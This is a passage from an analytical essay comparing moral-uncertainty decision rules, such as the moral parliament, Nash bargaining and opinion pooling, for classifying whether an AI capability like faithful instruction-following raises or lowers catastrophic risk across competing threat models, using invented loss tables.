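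### Moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. Someone may know how farmers treat pigs and still not know whether it is wrong to eat pork. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares the main responses to this uncertainty through the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the curry least. She gives a credence of 0.4 to a view on which only human welfare matters, 0.3 to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 0.1 to one that counts all animals, and 0.2 to one that flatly prohibits eating pork.

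Under the rule "my favourite theory", she follows the theory in which she has the highest credence, so she orders the pork pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. Under "my favourite option", she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine, because it is permissible on two of the views, with a combined credence of 0.5.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness works like minimising expected loss, except that it averages choiceworthiness, which is how strong the reasons for an option are according to one theory. Kira's example contains no figures to average, but Newberry and Ord think this rule would probably favour the lentil curry, because it is the only meal that avoids strong objections under every theory.

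### Following the favourite threat model

Applied to threat models, the favourite-theory rule is that a developer should act on whichever threat model has the highest credence. The rule gives no answer in the running example because misalignment and structural catastrophe both have a credence of 0.4, and advancing faithful instruction-following lowers the loss under misalignment but raises it under structural catastrophe.

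Breaking the tie wouldn't help much, because the result depends on how people divide up the threat models. If they split misalignment into two threat models with a credence of 0.2 each, structural catastrophe becomes the favourite and the capability counts as risk-increasing. If they split structural catastrophe instead, misalignment becomes the favourite and the capability counts as risk-reducing. Newberry and Ord describe the same problem in ethics. A person who is 90% sure of utilitarianism, but divides that credence equally among ten versions of it at 9% each, would have to follow a rival theory with a credence of 10%.

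The favourite-option rule doesn't depend on these divisions. Holding the capability back has the smallest loss of the three options under misuse and structural catastrophe, which have a combined credence of 0.6, so the rule selects it and the capability is classified as risk-increasing. But the rule ignores how much better one option is than another. It can never select audited access, because that isn't the best option under any threat model. Even if the losses from audited access were 8.1, 60.1 and 32.1 points, within about a tenth of a point of the best option under each threat model, the rule would still select holding the capability back.

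For threat models, expected choiceworthiness becomes the expected-loss calculation from earlier, so advance again beats hold back by 0.8 points, and audited access beats both. The calculation is harder for moral theories because there is no agreed way to compare how bad eating pork is under a theory that forbids it absolutely with how bad it is under a theory that adds up pleasure and pain. The loss table avoids this problem. One proposed fix for moral theories is to rescale each one so that its best available option scores 1 and its worst scores 0.

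After the loss table is rescaled this way, audited access scores 0.7 under misuse, 0.625 under misalignment and 0.75 under structural catastrophe, for a weighted average of 0.69. Hold back averages 0.6 and advance 0.4. Audited access still ranks first, but hold back now ranks above advance, because the 4 points at stake under structural catastrophe count for as much as the 16 under misalignment. Someone who trusts the table's common scale has no reason to rescale it, but voting has a similar effect, because a delegate who cares slightly has the same vote as one who cares a lot.

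### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, described a proposal he had been developing with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to your credence in the theory. The delegates bargain and then vote, and you do what the parliament decides. Bostrom presented this as a roughly correct metaphor and left many of the rules open.

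In the running example, a parliament of 100 delegates would have 20 for misuse, 40 for misalignment and 40 for structural catastrophe. In a simple majority vote on whether to advance the capability, 60 would vote to hold it back and 40 to advance it, so the capability would count as risk-increasing.

The same majority would reject audited access, because the misuse and structural delegates both prefer to hold the capability back and together outvote the misalignment delegates. Holding it back lowers the loss for the structural delegates by only 1 point, from 33 to 32, but raises it for the misalignment delegates by 10 points, from 66 to 76. The majority can ignore that increase because nobody can outvote it, which is the familiar problem of the tyranny of the majority.

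Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting. Each delegate casts one vote, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Before voting, the delegates can negotiate, propose new options and make deals. If the only options are advance and hold back, the delegates have nothing to negotiate, so advance has a 40% chance of winning and hold back has a 60% chance.

The procedure is meant to encourage compromise because every vote against a delegate's preferred option raises the chance of a result the delegate dislikes. Even a large majority gains by persuading a small minority to vote for something milder. The table shows each group's average loss from the 40/60 lottery and its loss if everyone votes for audited access.

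| | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/60 lottery | 16.0 | 69.6 | 33.6 |
| Audited access | 14 | 66 | 33 |

Audited access is better for every delegate, so they all have a reason to agree to it. Under simple majority voting, the misuse and structural delegates would have refused it, because their votes would have been enough to hold the capability back.

The agreement has to be binding, because every delegate gains by breaking it. Suppose all 100 delegates have promised to vote for audited access. If one misuse delegate secretly votes to hold back the capability, one percentage point of probability moves from audited access, which has a loss of 14 under misuse, to holding back, which has a loss of 8. This lowers the average loss under misuse by 0.06 points. If all the delegates break their promises, they return to the lottery they all wanted to avoid.

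*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a similar problem. Jane is torn between one theory that says it is good to create happy people and another that says it is gravely wrong to create anyone. If she divides her savings between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the two donations cancel out. Both theories imply that buying malaria nets would be better than splitting the money this way. But a representative of either theory, acting alone, would still fund the charity that theory favors, so the two representatives need a binding agreement to fund the nets instead.

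Real lotteries could also produce a result that almost nobody supports. To prevent this, Bostrom and Ord have the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes always wins. This deception would be hard to repeat in an actual parliament, but it can be repeated here because the delegates are imaginary. The delegates agree on audited access when it is available, so it wins. If they can only choose between advance and hold back, hold back wins by 60 votes to 40.

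### The Nash bargaining solution

The parliament doesn't specify which deal the delegates would reach when several are possible. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, fill this gap by dropping the vote and using a formula from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what happens if bargaining fails. An option's gain under a threat model is the loss at the disagreement point minus the loss from the option. The bargain is the option, or lottery between options, that maximises

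(gain under misuse)^0.2 × (gain under misalignment)^0.4 × (gain under structural catastrophe)^0.4

with the restriction that nobody may do worse than at the disagreement point. The exponents are the credences, so a gain under a more credible threat model has more influence on the product. They also make the formula indifferent to how people divide up the threat models. Splitting misalignment into two identical models with credences of 0.2 changes nothing, because a number to the power 0.2, multiplied by itself, is that number to the power 0.4.

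A product favours balanced gains. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, where the parties have equal weight, a deal that gives both of them a gain of 4 has a product of 16. A deal that gives them 2 and 6 has the same total gain, but its product is only 12. Nash showed that, without the exponents, this formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all of one party's scores by the same positive number doesn't change the bargain.
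- Pareto optimality: no other available deal is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions get identical results.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing a deal that the parties didn't choose doesn't change the bargain.

Adding credences as exponents gives up symmetry, since a threat model with a credence of 0.4 should have more influence than one with 0.2.

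Suppose the disagreement point gives each delegate the worst loss in their own column: 28 points for misuse, 76 for misalignment and 36 for structural catastrophe. No single action produces all three losses, but the point only has to serve as a baseline.

If developers can only advance the capability or hold it back, let *q* be the probability of advancing it. The gains are 20(1 − *q*) under misuse, 16*q* under misalignment and 4(1 − *q*) under structural catastrophe. Up to a constant factor, their weighted product is *q*^0.4 × (1 − *q*)^0.6, which is largest when *q* is 0.4. The bargain is therefore the same 40/60 lottery that proportional chances voting produced. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this result for two theories, and it holds for the three threat models here because the misuse and structural delegates both want to hold the capability back.

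With audited access available, the gains are as follows.

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold back | 20 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 40/60 lottery | 12 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Audited access | 14 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |

Audited access has the largest product, and mixing in any chance of advance or hold back would lower it. But the products don't classify the capability, because advance and hold back both score zero, since each leaves at least one party at its worst loss. To classify it, we have to remove audited access again and see which of the other two options is more likely in the lottery. Hold back is more likely, so the capability is risk-increasing.

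Averaging can also find a compromise, so this ability is not unique to the bargaining formula. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two theories and three options. The first option scores 1 under one theory and 0 under the other, the second has these scores reversed, and the third scores 0.7 under both. Bargaining selects the third option whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7, and averaging selects it over exactly the same range. Both methods also select audited access in the running example.

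Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to how the formula handles chance. Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the average of their logarithms, weighted by credence. This makes the rule cautious about leaving any one theory badly off, but the gains it uses are already averages over what might happen. Suppose a donor wants to divide a budget between reducing poverty and improving animal welfare because he doesn't know how much animals matter morally. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, then under the formula, dividing the budget is no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winner. They doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be just as happy with the coin.

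A developer could face a similar choice between releasing faithful instruction-following to 40% of its customers and holding a lottery with a 40% chance of releasing it to all of them. If losses are proportional to the number of customers, both plans have the same average loss, so the formula rates them equally. People who see a partial release as a way to limit the damage if they are wrong would probably not accept the lottery as a substitute.

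The formula also violates independence, the most disputed of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. If two threat models have equal credence and opposite verdicts, it ranks a coin toss between the two equally ranked options above either one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from averaging must violate at least one of the conditions.

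### The default decides

All these results depend on the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the delegates fail to agree. In an ordinary negotiation, there is usually some fact about what that outcome would be. Here the delegates are imaginary, so somebody has to choose a default for them, and that choice can determine the classification.

| If the delegates fail to agree | Bargain between advance and hold back | Bargain with audited access added |
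|---|---|---|
| Each suffers the worst loss in their column | 40/60 lottery | Audited access |
| They hold the 40/60 lottery | 40/60 lottery | Audited access, with a 3% chance of hold back |
| The developer holds back | Hold back | Hold back |
| The developer advances | Advance | Advance |

If the capability is held back when the delegates fail to agree, the misuse delegates already have their smallest loss, 8 points. Audited access would raise it to 14 and advancing would raise it to 28, so they block every change, as do the structural delegates. If the capability advances when they fail to agree, the misalignment delegates already have their smallest loss and refuse everything else. Credence has no effect in either case, because a single delegate could block a change as effectively as 40 could.

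The lottery in the second row is a less extreme default, but it still affects the bargain. Audited access lowers structural delegates' average loss by only 0.6 points, from 33.6 to 33. They lose little if the talks fail, so they are in a strong position and get a small chance of the result they want most.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several defaults, including the worst score under each theory, a lottery like the one above, and doing nothing, and find no obvious way to choose between them. For an AI developer, doing nothing with an unreleased capability means holding it back. For a regulator in a country where companies may release anything the law doesn't forbid, doing nothing means that the company advances it. The developer and the regulator could therefore classify the capability differently even if they agreed on every loss and every credence.

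The stronger party may also just get its way, which Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, calls "overpowering". In the running example, the 60 misuse and structural delegates would impose "hold back", and bargaining would give the same result as a majority vote. Plant thinks this would be rare if the parties expect to need one another's help later, because the others may then refuse to help a party that imposes its will now.

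Kaczmarek and colleagues give the most principled argument for a particular default. They replace the parliament with a market, in which each theory's representative owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the credence in that theory. If no deal is possible, each representative spends its share as it likes. A fund that gave the misuse threat model a credence of 0.2 would by default spend 20% of its budget on the projects that looked best under that model.

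That works well for money, but a decision to release a capability is harder to divide. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the credence in its view, and letting the representatives sign contracts before the draw. This lottery is the default in the second row of the table. The three disagree about whether to hold it if the outcome is still uncertain after the contracts are signed. One finds it plausible to randomise even over whether to push a man in front of a trolley, and another finds that wildly unattractive. Their alternative is to choose the most probable option. That would be to hold back if the only other option is to advance, and to give audited access if that is also available.

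Even an option that nobody would choose can move the default. Suppose the developer could also release the capability without any safety testing, with losses of 100 points under misuse, 70 under misalignment and 36 under structural catastrophe. Advance dominates this option, but if the disagreement point is the worst loss in each column, the misuse delegates' default rises from 28 to 100. Any agreement now looks like a large gain for them, which weakens their bargaining position. In the bargain between advance and hold back, the probability of advancing rises from 40% to about 48%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring dominated options when calculating the worst score under each theory.

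### Trading votes across capabilities

Bostrom thought that a theory's delegates, even if few, could still prevail on the issues that matter most to them by giving up influence elsewhere. His example is someone with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in utilitarianism, who might live selfishly in most respects but donate part of their income to research on existential risks. Delegates can only make such trades if they consider several decisions together.

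Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this can change the answer. In their example "two binary choices", Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She thinks two moral theories are equally likely to be right. Total utilitarianism implies that killing the one is slightly better than letting the two die, and that reducing extinction risk is a much better use of the money than helping the homeless. Commonsense morality implies that killing is much worse, and that helping the homeless is slightly better.

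| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The scores are listed for utilitarianism first, then for commonsense morality. If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, the result under Nash's formula is a coin toss both times, which gives an average score of 0 under both theories. If she bargains over them together, the result is to let the two die and fund work on extinction. This scores 9 under both theories, since each gets the option it favors in the choice where it has more at stake.

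The same thing can happen with AI capabilities. Suppose a developer must also decide whether to advance automated vulnerability discovery, the ability to find exploitable flaws in software. The table shows how many points advancing each capability would add to the loss under each threat model. The numbers in both rows are invented.

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful instruction-following | +20 | −16 | +4 |
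| Vulnerability discovery | +40 | −4 | +16 |

Vulnerability discovery helps criminals a great deal and gives its owners power over rivals, but it also helps defenders fix flaws that a misaligned system might exploit. For simplicity, we assume that the losses from the two capabilities can be added together and that audited access isn't available.

Considered separately, each capability has a 40% chance of being advanced, and both are classified as risk-increasing. Together, the two lotteries add an average of 24 points under misuse and 8 under structural catastrophe, and remove 8 under misalignment. Suppose the delegates instead agree to advance faithful instruction-following and hold back vulnerability discovery. This adds 20 points under misuse and 4 under structural catastrophe, and removes 16 under misalignment, so every delegate does better than with the lotteries. If the default is the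 worst loss in each column, Nash's formula also selects this bargain. The bargain changes the classification of faithful instruction-following from risk-increasing to risk-reducing, even though nobody has learned anything new about it.

In a parliament like Newberry and Ord's, the trade depends on the delegates' false belief about the lottery. Misuse and structural delegates together have 60 votes, so without the trade they would win both votes, hold back both capabilities and add no loss. They agree to a worse result because they think they might lose, so the deception protects the minority but leaves the majority worse off.

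Averaging avoids this problem when losses are additive. Advancing faithful instruction-following lowers expected loss by 0.8 points, and advancing vulnerability discovery raises it by 12.8. A decision-maker would advance the first capability and hold back the second, whether they made the two decisions together or a year apart.

Newberry and Ord describe a dilemma about how many decisions the parliament should bargain over at once. If it takes decisions one at a time, it can make a series of choices that is worse under every theory than another available series. Bargaining once over every decision it will ever face would be best in principle, but nobody could carry out that calculation. Newberry and Ord settle for using common sense to choose which decisions to combine.

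Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more definite rule, which is that the options should be the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both of her choices at once, so she should bargain over them together, but she can't decide on a complete plan for the rest of her life. The rule is harder to apply to institutions. A funder that approves 40 grants at one meeting could trade among all of them, while a regulator with authority over one product has nothing to trade, so the two could classify the same capability differently. Plant is less troubled by the choice of scale and takes it as a reminder that planning is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts.

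Majority voting can also produce a cycle, which trading doesn't always resolve. Newberry and Ord describe three equally likely theories that rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so the winner depends on which pair the parliament considers. The running example has no cycle because misuse and structural delegates form a majority and rank all three options in the same order. A longer list of threat models could easily produce a cycle.

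### Is bargaining better than averaging?

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, mainly because it treats chance oddly and depends on how people group decisions. The summary of Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), a working-paper version with the same title, gives the same tentative conclusion. They were more neutral in the version published in a journal in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote as calling bargaining "not obviously superior" to expected choiceworthiness, but not "clearly inferior" either.

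Greaves and Cotton-Barratt thought the most plausible defence of bargaining was its resistance to extreme theories. Plant makes this defence, as do Kaczmarek and colleagues. The defence relies on scale invariance. If a theory's representative claims that the stakes are ten times higher, the product of the parties' gains becomes ten times larger for every deal, so the same deal wins.

An extreme threat model that can control an average therefore has little influence on a bargain. Under expected loss, the earlier one-in-a-million threat model, which predicts suffering a thousand times worse than extinction, reversed the classification. Adding it to the bargain between advance and hold back, with the worst loss in each column as the default, would raise the chance of holding back from 60% to 60.00004%. That chance would be the same if the model predicted something a million times worse than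 extinction.

This resistance can fail if the parties can't use lotteries, because a party whose gain is zero then makes the whole product zero, however small its credence. If audited access were as bad as advance under the one-in-a-million threat model, the product for audited access would fall from 6.6 to zero. Allowing lotteries solves this, because a few-in-a-million chance of holding back is enough to satisfy the extra party.

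An unfavourable default can also give an improbable threat model too much influence. Suppose misalignment has a credence of 0.95, misuse has a credence of 0.05, and the only options are advance and hold back, with their usual losses. Expected loss is 58.4 points for advance and 72.6 for hold back, so averaging favours advance. Now suppose that failing to agree would mean a loss of 476 points under misalignment and 29 under misuse. Misalignment delegates then gain 416 points from advancing and 400 from holding back, which is nearly the same in proportion. Misuse delegates gain 1 point from advancing and 21 from holding back. Nash's formula selects hold back because the misalignment delegates need a deal much more than the misuse delegates do. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this result and say it is unclear whether real cases meet it.

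Plant also worries that delegates would oppose useful research. If you are 40% confident in one theory and suspect that studying ethics would raise that to 50%, the rival theory's delegates would oppose the study because they stand to lose influence. This looks serious for AI risk, where better evidence is badly needed. But someone who expects to end up at 50% should raise their credence to 50% now. And delegates who are certain that their threat model is right should expect good evidence to support it, so they could all welcome a well-designed experiment, though the result will disappoint some of them.

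The most serious problem with bargaining over threat models comes from scale invariance. Suppose new research showed that advancing faithful instruction-following would add only 0.004 points under structural catastrophe, instead of 4. Under averaging, the margin in favour of advancing would grow from 0.8 points to 2.4. Under bargaining, the 40 structural delegates would still prefer to hold the capability back, though they would hardly care, and the bargain between advance and hold back would still be a 40/60 lottery. They would gladly trade their votes for a concession on another capability, but when a decision-maker classifies one capability at a time, the misalignment delegates have nothing to offer them.

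## Should disputes about facts be settled by methods made for disputes about values?

Philosophers designed the moral parliament, and later adapted Nash's bargaining formula, to handle uncertainty that facts can't remove. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord note that someone who knows exactly what a £20 donation would achieve may still not know whether she is obliged to make it.

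The main objection to a parliament of threat models is that it treats a disagreement about facts as if it were a disagreement about values. Someone who knew all the consequences of releasing faithful instruction-following would know which threat model was right, and could be unsure only about how bad the outcome was.

### The missing unit

Averaging moral theories requires a common unit, which they may lack. Bargaining doesn't require one because, as Kaczmarek and colleagues point out, two parties can make a deal without comparing how much each of them cares. Threat models have a common unit, since the loss table measures every catastrophe in points.

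Bargaining when an average is available can lead to worse decisions. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a well-known puzzle about 100 miners trapped in one of two shafts as a flood approaches. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all 100, blocking the other drowns them all, and blocking neither saves 90. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking neither is clearly best, and averaging and bargaining both recommend it.

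Now suppose that blocking neither shaft would save only 40 miners, and that the miners have a 60% chance of being in shaft A, given the evidence. Blocking A saves 60 on average. If each shaft had a delegate, and the default was each delegate's worst outcome, Nash's formula would select a lottery with a 60% chance of blocking A, which saves only 52 on average. Eight more miners would die on average because the formula gives the less likely hypothesis a fair share of the decision. Some versions of bargaining replace the lottery with its most likely result, and would block A. But in the running example, that replacement selects "hold back" over "advance", which raises expected loss by 0.8 points.

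Kaczmarek and colleagues think that a good compromise is a more attractive aim under moral uncertainty than an optimal gamble. That may be right when a person has some reason to accommodate each of several moral outlooks, but there is no such reason to accommodate a hypothesis about where the miners are.

Even the bargaining model averages over factual possibilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every moral theory's delegate deals with factual uncertainty by maximising expected value. A utilitarian delegate unsure whether to fear misuse or misalignment would therefore calculate expected losses, as a single decision-maker would.

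The difference matters because Nash's formula penalizes an act for scoring unevenly across theories but not across possible facts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with two equally credible theories and two equally likely states of the world. Under both theories, one act scores 2 in one state and 1 in the other, but the theories disagree about which state gets the 2. Another act scores 2 under one theory and 1 under the other, whichever state holds. Both acts average 1.5. With a default of zero, the formula gives the first act √(1.5 × 1.5) = 1.5 and the second √(2 × 1) ≈ 1.41, so it ranks the first higher.

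Anyone who applies the formula to threat models must therefore decide which uncertainties get delegates. If "misalignment is the right account" is treated as a state of the world, averaging favours "advance" over "hold back", but if it gets a delegate, bargaining favours "hold back". Yet everyone averages over whether the attackers are terrorists or states, which is an uncertainty within the misuse column. It is hard to see why uncertainty between columns should be handled differently from uncertainty within one.

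### Evidence and old bargains

Evidence can refute a threat model, and a parliament can take seats away from that model's delegates as credence in it falls. But if two delegates have already made a deal based on evidence that later turns out to be poor, the decision-maker may end up governed by "the dead hand of her past empirical evidence", as Lloyd, one of Kaczmarek's co-authors, wrote in a reply to Plant's essay on internal bargaining.

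Suppose the delegates have agreed, as in the earlier trade, to advance faithful instruction-following and hold back automated vulnerability discovery. A year later, new evidence raises the credence in misalignment to 0.95 and lowers the credences in misuse and structural catastrophe to 0.02 and 0.03. Advancing vulnerability discovery would now reduce expected loss by about 2.5 points, but the agreement forbids it.

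Lloyd proposes following the deal that the delegates would have made with today's evidence. This stops outdated deals from binding later decisions, but it makes bargaining somewhat less effective. Research on AI risk is supposed to change people's credences in threat models, so no delegate could count on a promise being kept after the next important study.

### Two million-to-one bets

Plant considers whether bargaining should treat moral and factual uncertainty alike. He compares two choices, each between saving one life for certain and taking a long shot. The first long shot is a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. The second is converting someone to a religion that you think has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and according to which a conversion is worth as much as saving a billion lives. Both long shots have an expected value of 1,000 lives, so averaging favours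 both. Plant thinks taking the long shot is a mistake only in the second case.

Plant reports MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's reply that expected value theory gives enormous stakes just as much influence when the uncertainty is factual, so anyone who accepts this for facts should accept it for morality too. Plant answers that the two kinds of uncertainty may not be analogous. Under factual uncertainty, the outcome is certainly valuable but unlikely to happen, while under moral uncertainty it is certain to happen but probably worthless.

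If Plant is right, his argument gives little support to a parliament of threat models. An improbable threat model resembles the first case, because people doubt that the catastrophe would happen as described, but nobody doubts that preventing extinction would be valuable.

But his contrast isn't clear-cut, because whether a religion is true is at least partly a question of fact. The same problem affects Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example of a fanatical moral choice, in which a woman devotes her life to insects although she is almost sure they aren't sentient. Whether insects are sentient looks more like a factual question than a moral one. Perhaps people object to the flimsy evidence in these cases rather than to the moral uncertainty. If so, they should also object to a threat model that somebody has just made up, and bargaining's resistance to extreme claims would be an advantage. But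 that resistance applies to every claim of high stakes, including well-supported ones.

### Values in the severity scale

Defenders of the parliament can reply that threat models aren't purely factual. The loss table puts extinction, mass death and lasting tyranny on one scale, and people with different values would choose different scales.

This is true, but it supports a parliament of moral views rather than one of threat models. In a parliament of moral theories like Newberry and Ord's, all delegates could use the same credences in the threat models, but each would calculate expected losses using its own view of how severe the harms are. The delegates would then bargain only over their remaining disagreements.

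For example, suppose the structural column is based on lasting tyranny being half as bad as extinction. A delegate who thinks it is equally bad would double the column to 72 points for advance, 64 for hold back and 66 for audited access. With the usual credences, the expected losses are then 58.4, 57.6 and 55.6. That delegate prefers hold back to advance by 0.8 points, while a delegate who accepts the original severities prefers advance by the same margin. Both rank audited access first, so they need to bargain only if it isn't available.

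Even moral disagreements can be handled without bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that rescaling the moral theories and then averaging them also achieves much of what supporters of a moral parliament want.

Institutions don't always separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Kaczmarek and colleagues mention the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has divided money among "worldviews" that combine moral and factual positions. They also consider a donor who has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which one charity does five times as much good per dollar as another, and 0.4 in a theory that reverses the two. They calculate that averaging across the theories would lead the donor to give everything to the first charity.

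If the donor were instead unsure about a fact, such as which charity worked better, giving everything to the first would do 3.4 units of good per dollar on average, while a 60/40 split would do 3.08, about a tenth less. Plant notes that splitting can also make sense without moral uncertainty, because the first dollars given to a cause may do more good than later ones. A funder that supports work on both misuse and misalignment can rely on that reason alone.

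### Poorly founded credences

The parliament uses the same credences to decide how many delegates each threat model gets, and Nash's formula uses them as exponents, so neither method avoids another objection to averaging, that nobody knows the credences well enough. Giving a threat model 20 delegates out of 100 is hard to defend for someone who can't defend 0.2 as its probability. If the credences really are unusable, the natural response is a rule that doesn't need them, such as minimax regret.

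### Combining probabilities first

The case for bargaining is strongest for groups. Members of a company's board or a government committee may be convinced of different threat models, and they need a procedure they can all accept. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* makes a similar distinction in ethics, between research on a person's own uncertainty and research on disagreement among reasonable people. A real group also already has a default, such as what the company will do if the board can't agree, so nobody has to invent one.

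But a group that disagrees about facts can also combine its members' probabilities before it decides anything. Statisticians call this opinion pooling. There are two common methods:

- A linear pool is a weighted average of the members' probabilities.
- A geometric pool raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

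Suppose Ana and Ben have equal weight and agree on the losses in the table but have different credences. The last column shows how many points advancing the capability adds to expected loss compared with holding it back.

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Structural | Effect of advancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −8.4 |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | +6.8 |
| Linear pool | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.8 |
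| Geometric pool | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | +0.8 |

The linear pool gives the credences used in the running example, so it classifies the capability as risk-reducing. The geometric pool classifies it as risk-increasing. Ana and Ben disagree most about misalignment, and a geometric mean falls further below an ordinary average the more the numbers differ. For misalignment, the geometric mean is √(0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.26 before rescaling, while the ordinary average is 0.40. Audited access has the smallest expected loss under both pools.

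Each method has an advantage, and the geometric pool's is that it gives the same result whether people update on evidence before or after pooling. Suppose an experiment produces a result four times as likely under misalignment as under either of the other threat models. With the geometric pool, the group's credence in misalignment becomes 0.67 whether Ana and Ben update their own credences before pooling or update the pooled credence afterwards. With the linear pool, it becomes 0.61 if they update first and 0.73 if they pool first.

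The linear pool is safer when people divide up the threat models differently. Suppose all of Ana's credence in misalignment is for a sudden takeover, and all of Ben's is for a gradual loss of control. The geometric pool gives both possibilities a probability of zero, because one person's zero makes the whole product zero. The linear pool still gives misalignment a total probability of 0.40. This seems the more important advantage for a list of catastrophes that nobody can divide up with much confidence.

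If the members also disagree about losses, they shouldn't average the credences and the losses separately. Suppose one member gives the misuse model a credence of 0.1 and thinks advancing adds 10 points of loss if that model is right, while another gives it 0.3 and thinks advancing adds 30. Misuse then contributes 1 point to the first member's expected loss and 9 to the second's, for an average of 5. Multiplying the average credence by the average loss gives only 4, and the 1-point difference is larger than the 0.8-point margin in the running example.

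### Majorities that contradict themselves

Groups often vote on claims instead of pooling probabilities. Suppose a board of three agrees to hold back faithful instruction-following if it would both seriously help malicious users and do little to prevent catastrophe from misalignment. Otherwise, the board will advance it.

| | Seriously helps malicious users? | Does little against misalignment? | Decision |
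|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Hold back |
| Second member | Yes | No | Advance |
| Third member | No | Yes | Advance |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Advance |

Each member's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The board would therefore classify the capability as risk-increasing if it voted on the premises, but as risk-reducing if it voted directly on the conclusion. Whoever decides which of these the board votes on could determine the classification.

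The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit called this problem the discursive dilemma. They proved that no procedure, including majority voting, can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it allows members any consistent set of opinions, gives every member equal influence and applies the same rule to every claim.

Pooling probabilities removes the contradiction. Suppose each "yes" in the table means a probability of 0.9, each "no" means 0.1, and each member treats the two premises as independent. The members then give probabilities of 0.81, 0.09 and 0.09 that both premises are true. The linear pool, which averages the members' probabilities, gives 0.63 for each premise but only 0.33 for both, so the group thinks that each premise is probably true but that they probably aren't both true. The board must pool the members' probabilities for the combination directly, because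 the premises are no longer independent after averaging and multiplying their pooled probabilities would give 0.40.

### The incentive to exaggerate

A specialist who supplies one column of a committee's loss table might gain by entering false figures, though someone who fills in the whole table alone would not. If a misuse specialist reports a loss of 33 points for advancing instead of 28, the expected loss from advancing rises to 45.0 points, and holding back wins by 0.2. If a misalignment specialist then reports 80 for holding back instead of 76, advancing wins by 1.4. Each specialist has a reason to keep exaggerating, and members who report honestly lose influence.

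Bargaining offers partial protection, because exaggerating all of one party's stakes equally doesn't change the Nash bargain. But a party can still gain by lying about its loss under a compromise. Suppose all three options are available, the default is the worst loss in each column, and the misuse representative claims that audited access has a loss of 24 points instead of 14, perhaps by saying that audits catch hardly anyone. Nash's formula then selects a lottery with about a 24% chance of hold back and a 76% chance of audited access, instead of audited access for certain. This lowers the true average loss under misuse from 14 points to about 12.5.

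Members can exaggerate credences too. If Ben moves his 0.1 for misalignment to misuse, the linear pool favours hold back by 1.0 point. In a geometric pool, the same move would reduce the pooled credence in misalignment to zero. Members may also influence the result without saying anything false. Plant credits Kaczmarek with the suggestion that delegates would look for information that persuades the others to share their existing preferences, as people often do. Their choice of studies might then be biased even if each study was sound.

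Paying forecasters for accuracy encourages honesty about events whose outcomes will soon be known. It works badly for extinction, since nobody could collect the payment. When there are only two options, a group could instead ask each member to estimate the effect of advancing the capability and take the median. Suppose Carla joins Ana and Ben and estimates an effect of +1.0. The median is then +1.0, which favours holding back, and it stays there even if Ben raises his estimate from +6.8 to +100. But the average of the three honest estimates is −0.2, which favours advancing, because Ana thinks holding back would do great harm. The median protects the group from Ben's exaggeration by ignoring the size of every estimate, including Ana's honest one.

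## How far must the estimates move before each verdict changes?

The options are so close that a small exaggeration or honest error by one specialist can reverse the classification. Under expected loss, advancing faithful instruction-following beats holding it back by only 0.8 points. To find out how large an error must be to change the verdict under each rule, we can change one estimate at a time until the classification reverses.

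### Break-even credences

The break-even credence is the credence at which two options have equal expected loss. The three credences add up to 1, so if the credence in misalignment changes, the other two must change to compensate. The calculation below keeps misuse and structural catastrophe in their 1 to 2 ratio from the loss table. If *m* is the credence in misalignment, misuse has a credence of (1 − *m*)/3 and structural catastrophe has a credence of 2(1 − *m*)/3.

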